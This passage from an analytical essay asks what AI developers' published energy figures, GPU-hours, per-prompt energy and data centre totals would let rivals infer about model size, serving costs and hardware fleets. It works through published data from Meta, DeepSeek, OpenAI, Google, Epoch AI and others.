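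Taking a square root reduces the effect of errors in the compute. The 2.5-fold range from the tonnage becomes a roughly 1.6-fold range in size, from about 480 to 750 billion parameters. But the true size lies outside that range because the assumed ratio was wrong, an error that better energy data would not have fixed.

Two common practices now make the inference much worse. Developers often train small models for far longer than the efficient ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run for the rest of its life. Many also use mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a small share of the parameters work on each token. Training compute depends on these active parameters, so it is a poor guide to the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, tabulates the compute of several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large. DeepSeek (2024) published the parameter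 and token counts needed to add DeepSeek-V3:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters by the 20-token rule | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 560 billion | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 165 billion | 37 billion | 671 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 120 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 13 billion | 400 billion |

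Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large took similar amounts of compute to train, but Trinity Large has 50 times as many parameters. A rival who saw only the energy used by the two runs could not have told which was which. Estimating Qwen3-8B's size from its training compute, using the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, gives 15 times the actual size, because Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens.

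An energy figure can reveal roughly how much data a model was trained on if the developer has released its weights. The weights show how many active parameters the model has, so anyone can estimate the number of training tokens from the compute that the energy figure implies. For a closed model, whose size and token count are both secret, the energy figure reveals only their approximate product.

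### What a rival would gain

Most directly, a rival could use energy data to tell whether a competitor's new model took ten times the compute of its last one or only twice as much, and plan its own spending accordingly. Comparing two runs by the same developer removes some of the guesswork, since errors that affect both equally cancel out. The comparison can still be misleading if the hardware has changed. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on newer chips that did more work per joule, so its training used almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model but produced only about 31 times the emissions Meta had disclosed for that model.

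GPU-hours can also be converted into a dollar cost. DeepSeek priced V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each, or $5.576 million in total. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours would have cost about $62 million. Neither figure is the full cost of developing the model, because both exclude the experiments and failed attempts that came before the final run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against using the cost of the last training run to judge what frontier models cost. An energy figure for the final run also excludes that earlier work.

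A rival could learn something more valuable by comparing compute with performance. If a competitor's model matched the rival's own using a third of the compute, the rival would know that a better method existed and roughly how much compute it saved, which could justify searching for it. DeepSeek gave the industry this kind of signal with V3, which outperformed the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B after training for about one eleventh as many GPU-hours.

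The energy figure wouldn't reveal the training method, though, and two developers that use the same amount of electricity can end up with models of very different quality. Meta reports that it repeatedly trained small models on candidate data mixtures for Llama 3 before settling on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in various languages. It also found that finishing training with a little high-quality mathematical data substantially improved the 8B model's scores on two mathematics tests but hardly affected the 405B model's. A competitor could save months by knowing these things, but couldn't deduce them from the energy figure.

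### Developers that publish their GPU-hours

Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published GPU-hours for models whose weights they released. GPU-hours reveal compute more directly than energy does, because a rival does not have to guess the PUE, the grid or the power draw.

DeepSeek's disclosure shows that a rival can estimate training compute fairly closely from the chip type and GPU-hours. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. If the chips ran at 30–45% of their peak BF16 speed, the GPU-hours imply between 3.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The parameter and token counts give 3.3 × 10²⁴. The main source of error is the number format, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8. A rival who applied the same utilisation to the FP8 peak would have got an estimate about twice as high.

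OpenAI was more selective about what it disclosed. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". The model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the hours correspond to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train 5.1 billion active parameters on nearly 100 trillion tokens. If OpenAI used FP8, the figure could be nearly 200 trillion. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens.

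Those estimates may be much too high. OpenAI also trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the results. If the 2.1 million hours include that stage, less compute went into training on text. Reinforcement learning also tends to leave chips less busy, because much of the time goes to generating answers. Even so, the GPU-hours suggest that OpenAI used an unusually large amount of text for a model with so few active parameters, a fact that OpenAI's wording concealed. OpenAI apparently considered the token count more sensitive than the hours, or didn't expect anyone to estimate the count from the hours.

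There is no public evidence that these disclosures harmed any of the three companies. Meta published GPU-hours and emissions for Llama 2 in 2023 and again for Llama 3.1 in 2024, which it would have had little reason to do if the first disclosure had helped its rivals. But all three companies also gave away their models' weights, which would have helped competitors far more than the GPU-hours, and nobody could have separated the two effects.

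Older closed models make a fairer comparison. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists parameters, training tokens and compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 and for Google's LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, none of which had public weights. It gives PaLM's training compute as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rivals could learn the scale of these runs without energy data.

Other developers did learn from DeepMind's Chinchilla. Meta trained LLaMA 65B, released in 2023, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter, almost exactly the ratio DeepMind had recommended with Chinchilla the year before. But DeepMind had published that ratio as a research finding, after training hundreds of models to establish it, and Chinchilla's energy use would not have revealed it.

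## Does energy per prompt reveal model size and efficiency?

Google and OpenAI have each published an energy figure for a typical request to an assistant built on closed models. Such a figure offers a starting point for estimating a model's size. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so on the same chips a larger model generally uses more energy per token. But how a developer runs the model can affect energy use as much as the model's size does.

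### What determines the energy of an answer

A model first processes the whole input at once, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which usually takes most of the energy. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's active parameters from memory. Operators reduce the energy per token by batching, or processing many users' answers together so that one fetch serves all of them. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on NVIDIA's H100 and its successor, the B200, and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Larger batches also make each user wait longer, so a developer that promises fast replies uses more energy.

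Long answers use more energy per token as well as more tokens. To generate each new token, the model reads the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. A longer cache takes up more memory, leaving room for fewer users' answers in each batch. Chung and colleagues show the effect with Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, running on a single B200 GPU. An ordinary chat answer averaged 627 tokens at 0.151 joules each. With reasoning switched on for hard problems, answers averaged 7,035 tokens at 0.312 joules each, using 23 times as much energy per answer.

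Long inputs also increase energy use, especially for agents, which add a growing record of their earlier steps to each new request. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, calculate that a typical agentic request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Operators can remove 93% of the prefill energy by saving and reusing the processed input. The request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one, because the chips must read the long record for every token they generate.

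Energy per prompt also varies with hardware. At matched response speeds, Chung and colleagues found that the B200 typically used 35% less energy per token than the H100, but individual results ranged from 82% less to 53% more. The 8-bit FP8 format usually saved energy in large batches but used more in small ones. Operators also keep spare machines running for surges in demand, and these use electricity while idle.

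### Google's study of Gemini

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google calculated its figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt for May 2025. Google metered the power supplies of the machines running every model behind the Gemini app, including the small models that rank answers and route prompts. It added the energy used by idle machines and data centre overhead, then divided the total by the number of prompts.

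| Component | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

The study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app and leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside the data centre. At a press briefing, Google's Partha Ranganathan said that including the AI answers in Google Search could mean comparing "apples and oranges", according to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*.

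Google also reports emissions of 0.03 grams per prompt. This figure uses its market-based rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware. At the location-based rate Google reported for the same year, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would account for about 0.08 grams per prompt.

Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is the average for one unnamed model, probably whichever one handled most everyday requests. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and publishes the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Long prompts to that model raise the figure, but prompts to models that use more energy don't.

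Google reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of its machines. Some secondary sources give a larger energy saving, such as the 47-fold cut reported in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies that buy AI services. In Google's paper, 47-fold is the reduction in market-based emissions from electricity, which also reflects cleaner power, and total emissions fell 44-fold.

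The 33-fold gain may also overstate how much any one model improved. If a light model's share of prompts grew from 49% to 51%, Google's median would drop to that model's average, even if no model had become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues attribute part of the gain to smaller models such as Gemini Flash, which Google trains with the help of its larger ones.

### Altman's figure for ChatGPT

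Sam Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave no method. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) notes that he did not specify the query length, hardware or mix of models, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI measured or estimated the figure. Readers also can't tell whether it includes cooling or idle machines.

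We can therefore conclude little from the similarity of the two companies' figures. If Altman counted only the accelerators, the comparable Google figure is 0.14 watt-hours, and ChatGPT used more than twice as much energy per request. If he counted everything, ChatGPT used about 40% more. Google's figure is also a kind of median, while Altman's is an average over all queries.

### Estimating a model's size from one prompt

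Google's breakdown gives a rival the best starting point, because it separates the accelerators from everything else. Their 0.14 watt-hours equals about 504 joules. The rival then needs to guess two things, the number of tokens and how many useful operations the chips did per joule:

active parameters = (accelerator energy ÷ tokens) × useful operations per joule ÷ 2

Open models provide a guide to the operations per joule. The Qwen 3 32B measurements work out at about 4.3 × 10¹¹ for chat and 2.1 × 10¹¹ for reasoning, well below the H100's BF16 peak of 1.41 × 10¹². Google designs its own chips, so a cautious rival might allow anything from 10¹¹ to 7 × 10¹¹. If it also allowed for 200 to 1,000 tokens, it would get these estimates:

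| Tokens per prompt | Active parameters at 10¹¹ operations per joule | Active parameters at 7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 126 billion | 880 billion |
| 1,000 | 25 billion | 176 billion |

The highest estimate is 35 times the lowest. The estimates in the table are consistent with either a mid-sized open model or one twice as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

A rival that runs its own chatbot can narrow the guesses, since it knows how long typical conversations are and how efficiently its own chips work. If it assumed 300 to 500 tokens and 2 to 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, it would estimate 100 to 340 billion active parameters. But Elsworth and colleagues mention that Gemini uses mixture-of-experts designs, which tend to do fewer useful operations per joule. Published measurements imply about 1.1 × 10¹¹ for Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B A22B and only 3 × 10¹⁰ for DeepSeek-R1, both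 on long reasoning answers. With those values, the same 504 joules would imply 16 to 92 billion active parameters, which doesn't overlap with the first range. The rival's assumption about the design would affect the estimate more than Google's measurement did.

Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours is even less help. Before he published it, the research group Epoch AI had estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT prompt, assuming that the model had about 100 billion active parameters. Altman's figure doesn't confirm that assumption, because a much larger or smaller model could use the same energy per prompt. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.39 watt-hours for a typical query to Llama 3.1 405B and 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 uses less than a tenth as many parameters per token.

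### A named model on named hardware

The estimates improve considerably if a developer publishes energy per token for a particular model and identifies the chips. Oviedo and colleagues collected measurements in which Llama 3.1 70B used 0.08 watt-hours and Llama 3.1 405B used 0.35, with both models in the same 16-bit format and producing answers of the same length. A rival who knew the size of the smaller model and assumed that energy rises in proportion to size would estimate 306 billion parameters for the larger one, which is 24% too low but far better than a 35-fold range.

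More sophisticated methods could do better. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues derived a formula that predicts energy from a model's internal dimensions, such as its number of layers, and from the lengths of the input and output. Across 13 models on H100s, its average error was 12%, without adjusting the formula for each model. A rival could run the formula backwards to find which dimensions fit a published energy figure. Several combinations would fit, but most would imply roughly the same total size.

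Both methods depend on the model being dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The table below shows the sizes a rival would estimate for three mixture-of-experts models by assuming they were dense and comparing them with Qwen 3 32B. All measurements are for long answers on B200s. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is a median, while the others come from each model's most efficient setup, so DeepSeek-R1 looks somewhat larger than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

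| Model | Energy per token (joules) | Size the rival would estimate | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B A3B | 0.09 | 9 billion | 3 billion | 30 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B | 0.4 | 41 billion | 22 billion | 235 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.4 | 240 billion | 37 billion | 671 billion |

Every estimate falls between the model's active and total parameter counts. Energy depends partly on the total because the operator needs enough chips to hold all the parameters in memory, including those a given token doesn't use. A rival could at least conclude that the active count was lower than its estimate and the total higher, which might be enough to tell a small model from a very large one.

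Energy per token depends on how the operator uses a chip as well as on which chip it is. When Chung and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one H100, the chip had room for only 64 answers at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. A rival who knew only that the model ran on H100s could therefore misjudge its size by a factor of three. A developer could take advantage of this by telling customers which chip it uses but withholding the batch size, the number of answers processed at once.

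### Serving cost and volume

Energy per token reveals more about what a model costs to run than about its size, because energy is a good guide to chip time, which costs much more than the electricity. Oviedo and colleagues assume that a busy server with eight H100s draws about 70% of its rated 10.2 kilowatts. With cooling, that is roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, so each joule corresponds to about a thousandth of a second on one chip.

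Suppose a developer charges $10 per million output tokens and reports that its model uses 2 joules per token in total. A million tokens would then take about 0.56 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its training run, they would cost $1.11, leaving a margin of nearly 90% before the costs of training, staff and idle chips. A rival who learned this would know how far it could undercut the price and how far the developer could cut its own in response. Large customers could use the same calculation to negotiate discounts.

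The calculation also works for ChatGPT, though less reliably. If OpenAI served the average query on H100s and Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours covers all the energy used, a query takes the equivalent of about 1.2 seconds on one chip, which would cost about 0.07 cents to rent. Electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about 4% of that. OpenAI's true cost is probably higher, because idle chips cost the same to rent as busy ones but use less power.

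*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* treats efficiency as the main commercial sensitivity. It lists batch sizes, hardware utilisation and the energy use of individual models among the facts developers have reasonable grounds to protect. Google nonetheless published several such facts. Its paper reports that idle machines account for about a tenth of the energy per prompt, and that its accelerators use 0.10 watt-hours per prompt in the most efficient tenth of its data centres, compared with 0.14 across the fleet. A rival could compare its own operations with those numbers without knowing Gemini's size.

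Such comparisons go out of date quickly. If Google's energy per prompt really fell 33-fold in one year, a rival reading a year-old figure would learn little about the current cost of serving Gemini. This weakens the case for never publishing the figures more than the case for delaying publication.

A system that produces more tokens per joule can also serve more customers from the same electricity supply. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* describes power as the factor that often limits new capacity. A company with 100 megawatts available for inference could produce 100 million tokens a second at 1 joule per token, including overhead, but half as many at 2 joules. A rival that knew the company's power supply could therefore use energy per token to estimate the most the company could sell.

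Anyone who knows the energy per prompt and the number of prompts can estimate total load. Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those queries would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 35 megawatts. The researchers calculate that a single 30-megawatt data centre running at 80% would use just under 600 megawatt-hours a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the 35-megawatt load would cost OpenAI a little over $600 million a year.

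Conversely, if OpenAI published ChatGPT's yearly electricity use and its average per query, anyone could divide the first by the second to get the number of queries, even though each figure seems harmless alone. This would do OpenAI little harm while it announces its query count anyway, but it would harm Google more, since Google withheld Gemini's count. Google's use of a median gives it some protection, because the calculation requires the mean.

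### What prices, speed and outside estimates already show

Rivals already have some information about closed models, because anyone can buy access to one, count the tokens in its answers and time how fast they arrive.

Prices set a rough ceiling on cost if the developer isn't selling at a loss, but they are a poor guide to energy use. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. An estimate based on spending gives 13.4 tonnes of emissions, while one based on tokens gives 3.7 to 5.4. The spending estimate is higher because an expensive model uses less electricity per dollar than the sector average. A rival can't tell from the price alone whether a model is expensive to run or just profitable, but an energy figure would help.

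Response speed provides some evidence about hardware. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered more slowly than GPT-4o, although it was supposedly the smaller model. Microsoft's cloud served GPT-4o mini 47% faster than OpenAI did. The paper concludes that OpenAI was probably running it on older A100 chips. That is plausible, but larger batches would also have slowed the answers.

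Jegham and colleagues then estimated energy by multiplying the time an answer takes by the server's power and dividing by the number of users sharing the server. For a 300-token answer from GPT-4o, they got 0.42 watt-hours, reasonably close to the 0.34 that Altman published a month later. But the method can be far off. It gives 1.99 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, over nine times what a benchmark measured at the chips for a slightly longer answer. It also doesn't estimate model size, because the researchers assume that closed flagship models have more than 70 billion parameters and run on eight chips.

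The weakest input is the batch size. Jegham and colleagues assumed that eight users share a server, and doubling that number would halve their energy estimate. A rival can instead estimate the batch size from Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average query. If that query resembles Jegham and colleagues' short one and their other assumptions are right, the batch size is about ten. These are strong assumptions, but a developer could remove the need for most of them by naming the model, the chips and the length of the answer. That disclosure would give the public a better energy figure, but it would also give rivals a good estimate of how many users the developer serves at once.

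Outside estimates have become more systematic since then. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models, along with a public dashboard. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) describes the group's founders as AI industry alumni. According to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the method draws on more than 2,400 test runs of open models on known hardware. It estimates each closed model's energy per token from that of the open models that perform most like it.

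Rivals can use these estimates too, so a developer that withholds its figures hides only the difference between the estimated and actual energy use. That difference could still be valuable, because CLEER infers a closed model's energy use from open models and could easily miss a saving that no open developer has achieved. Publishing a measured figure well below the estimate would alert competitors to that saving.

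## What do company and site totals reveal about hardware?

A total for a data centre or company is better evidence about the number, type and location of the developer's accelerators than about any one model. It covers many models, so it reveals little about each. Rivals want the hardware information because the accelerators limit both the size of the developer's next training run and the number of customers it can serve.

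### From power to chips

Outsiders can estimate the number of accelerators at a site from the power it can draw:

number of accelerators = site power ÷ peak PUE ÷ IT watts per accelerator

IT power is the power that reaches the computers. The watts per accelerator include a share of the power used by the rest of the server, the network and the storage. Peak PUE is the site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power. It is usually a little above the yearly average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centres, assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

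Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 2,090 watts for each B200-generation chip in NVIDIA's GB200 servers. One gigawatt of IT power could therefore run about 478,000 of these chips. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and power conversion, the number falls to 399,000 at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 342,000 at 1.4.

The type of chip matters as much as the number. Epoch AI compares fleets by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For 1 gigawatt of IT power, its figures give:

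| Chip | IT watts per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,453 | 688,000 | 688,000 |
| NVIDIA B200 (in GB200 servers) | 2,090 | 478,000 | 1.21 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 1.15 million | 754,000 |

A rival who knew only that a site was rated at 1 gigawatt could narrow its computing capacity only to between about 490,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The low figure applies if the site uses H100s and the rating includes overhead, and the high figure if it uses B200s and the rating excludes overhead. The site's opening date usually rules out some chips.

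OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put the power of the company's whole fleet at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, to show that revenue had grown in step with compute. OpenAI has also announced a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030*.

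Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix NVIDIA was selling each year. It also treats the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power, which it considers the most likely meaning, though OpenAI didn't specify. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The conversion rate changes every year as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical power tripled.

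OpenAI therefore volunteered roughly what a rival would try to estimate from its yearly electricity use. It evidently valued impressing investors and customers more than hiding the size of its hardware fleet.

### What a year's energy adds

A site that drew 1 gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 million megawatt-hours, but no site draws that much power constantly. A rival that knows a site's capacity can use its yearly energy use to calculate its load factor, the average power divided by the capacity.

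Published load factors vary partly because some analysts divide a site's average demand by its peak demand, while others divide it by the site's stated maximum capacity. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the data centre company CloudHQ, uses peak demand and puts data centres' load factors at 80–90%. Peak demand is typically well below stated capacity, according to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. A site with 1,000 megawatts of capacity that peaked at 700 and averaged 600 would have a load factor of 86% relative to its peak and 60% relative to its capacity.

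Uncertainty about how heavily data centres are used has a large effect on outside estimates. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) studied 403 of the largest American data centres, using satellite images to check their records. It assumed average loads of between 48% and 70% of capacity, which gave 68 to 99 TWh of electricity and 37 to 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Four months earlier, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), the team had given a single figure of more than 52 million tons, close to the top of the later range. Bloomberg similarly had to allow for between 60% and 100% use of the gas plants that companies plan to build at data centres, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026).

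Rivals could use a developer's load factor to judge whether it has spare chips. A developer that is short of chips may have to limit its customers' use or delay a training run, while one with spare chips can cut prices. But electricity use is an imprecise guide to how busy the chips are, because idle chips draw power too. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data centre operators, puts the utilisation of AI hardware closer to 70% than 100%, even for training.

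A yearly energy total is harder to interpret when a company is growing quickly. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the start of 2025 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 1.13 gigawatts. Suppose OpenAI revealed that its computers used 7 TWh that year. Its load factor would be 71% based on average capacity, but 42% based on year-end capacity, which would suggest a lot of idle hardware. A rival would need to know when each block of chips came online to tell an underused fleet from a busy one that was growing quickly.

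### What rivals can already see

Announcements are the easiest evidence to find but the least reliable. Uptime Institute has identified more than 350 proposals since 2021 for data centre campuses of over 100 megawatts. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), it expects developers to build half of them, and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so only about a quarter of the announced power would be used. Requests for grid connections are also inflated, because companies can ask for power they never take. TechInformed's *AI demand turns data center capacity into a performance problem* reports a survey by Capgemini's research arm in which about 19% of data centres' power requests never materialised.

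Securities filings are more reliable, because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. They can also reveal a customer's business. Meta signed a $14.2 billion cloud contract with CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity. CoreWeave then reported about $2 billion of revenue for the first quarter of 2026. One customer accounted for 45% of that revenue, another for 20%, and no other for more than 10%. Epoch AI concluded that the two largest were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore spending at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate, so most of the capacity it had rented was not yet running.

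Local permits contain engineering details. Data centres usually need air permits for their backup diesel generators, and the applications list the generators' number and size. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it can be much lower. Applications for gas turbines sometimes include building plans and the owner's name.

Satellite images show what a company has built. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment visible in the images. It identifies the type of equipment, counts the fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. At one Google building in Omaha, it found seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

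Epoch AI says its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. The method also doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. In early December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

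Anyone can use Epoch AI's data, and companies can buy more from other sources. SemiAnalysis sells businesses a data centre model that also draws on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

A site's yearly energy use would not be much better evidence of its capacity than these images. To estimate capacity from energy use, a rival would have to assume a load factor, and the range that Guidi and colleagues used, 48% to 70%, gives an uncertainty of almost 1.5-fold. The energy total is most useful when combined with the images, which supply the capacity.

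Satellite images can't show whose work the chips are doing. Developers rent from cloud companies under arrangements that are often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. Rivals also make estimates. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of what OpenAI had. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small, but the estimate is higher than Anthropic's spending would suggest, since Anthropic reportedly paid only 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

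### The estimate of Anthropic's emissions

In November 2026 Better Data Center Project published the most detailed attempt so far to estimate a renting developer's footprint without the developer's help. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas* that the project began with Anthropic's computing contracts, which it found in securities filings, press reports and statements by partners such as Amazon and SpaceX. The contracts totaled 15 gigawatts by October, but the project could link only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites in the United States.

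The project then worked out where each site's additional electricity would come from. About 2.5 gigawatts will come from gas turbines and engines at the data centres themselves. For the rest, the project counted new gas plants on the grid and existing plants that operators would run at higher output to meet extra demand. It counted no renewable power, because Anthropic had made no commitments to new wind or solar farms in the United States. This method gives a 2028 mix of about 87% gas and 11% coal.

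Finally, the project estimated how much electricity the sites would use and multiplied it by the emission rates of those plants. It estimated emissions of 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. The middle estimate is slightly more than all of California's power plants emitted in 2024, and slightly less than the latest location-based emissions from purchased electricity at Google, Microsoft and Meta combined, about 33 million tonnes. The comparison with those companies is loose because their figures are based on the average mix on each grid, not the plants that respond to extra demand.

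According to Cornelißen, Anthropic hasn't disputed the general picture. Anthropic says on its website that much of its new power comes from natural gas because gas is available quickly, and that it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power.

The top of the range is more than twice the bottom, which the project attributes to uncertainty about Anthropic's average power use, including cooling and how heavily the chips will run. The fuel accounts for very little of the difference, since the project's estimates of carbon intensity run only from about 0.47 to 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the emissions by the carbon intensity gives roughly 35 to 80 TWh of electricity. The low figure would match 5.9 gigawatts running at about 70% of capacity, and the high one 9.6 gigawatts at about 95%. If the range was calculated this way, uncertainty about which sites Anthropic will use contributes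 a factor of 1.6, and uncertainty about the load contributes about 1.4.

The range also excludes the 5.4 to 9.1 of the 15 gigawatts that the project couldn't place. Outsiders therefore know much more about Anthropic's fuel than about its sites or its load. An audited electricity total for 2028 would establish how much power Anthropic used. Rivals could work out from it whether the contracted capacity had arrived on time, but not which sites Anthropic was using or which chips were in them.

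### How much a disclosed total would add

For a cloud company with many kinds of work, a total adds very little to what outsiders can estimate about its AI division's hardware. Google's chips run search, advertising and other companies' software as well as the Gemini models of its AI division, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Google had between 2.6 and 4.6 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of them, or 1.0 to 2.6 million. If Google disclosed a total of 3.42 million, Epoch AI's middle estimate, the range for DeepMind would only narrow to between 1.1 and 2.3 million. Meta's split between its AI laboratory and its recommendation systems is just as unclear, and Epoch AI calls its own assumption about it "vibe-sy".

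A separate figure for AI in these companies' reports would reveal far more than the company totals, because outsiders would no longer have to guess AI's share. The competitive argument for withholding is therefore much stronger for the AI figure than for the totals, which Google, Microsoft and Meta publish anyway. The AI figure is also the one the public most lacks.

A total reveals more about a developer that rents, if its report counts the rented computers. Nearly all of such a developer's electricity goes to AI, and satellites can't distinguish its chips from those of the data center owner's other customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2025. If Anthropic disclosed that its computers had averaged 0.9 gigawatts in December, a rival assuming a load factor of 60–80% would estimate a capacity of 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts. The top of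 that range is about 1.3 times the bottom, compared with nearly twice for Epoch AI's range. An annual figure would be less useful, for the same reason as in OpenAI's case.

That improvement might help OpenAI or Google predict when Anthropic could train a larger model or serve more customers. They would still have to guess the mix of chips, since Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. But raising the assumed share of Amazon's Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing power by only 15%. OpenAI would have less to lose than Anthropic from disclosing a total, because OpenAI has already published its capacity in gigawatts.

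When one company uses a site only for AI, outsiders don't have to divide the site's total among companies or uses. They may also already know its capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a public page on Meta's site in Ohio, lists 471 megawatts of IT power and 536,000 H100-equivalents, and projects that both will more than double. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, roughly 350 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can calculate this upper limit on a training run there without data on Meta's electricity use.

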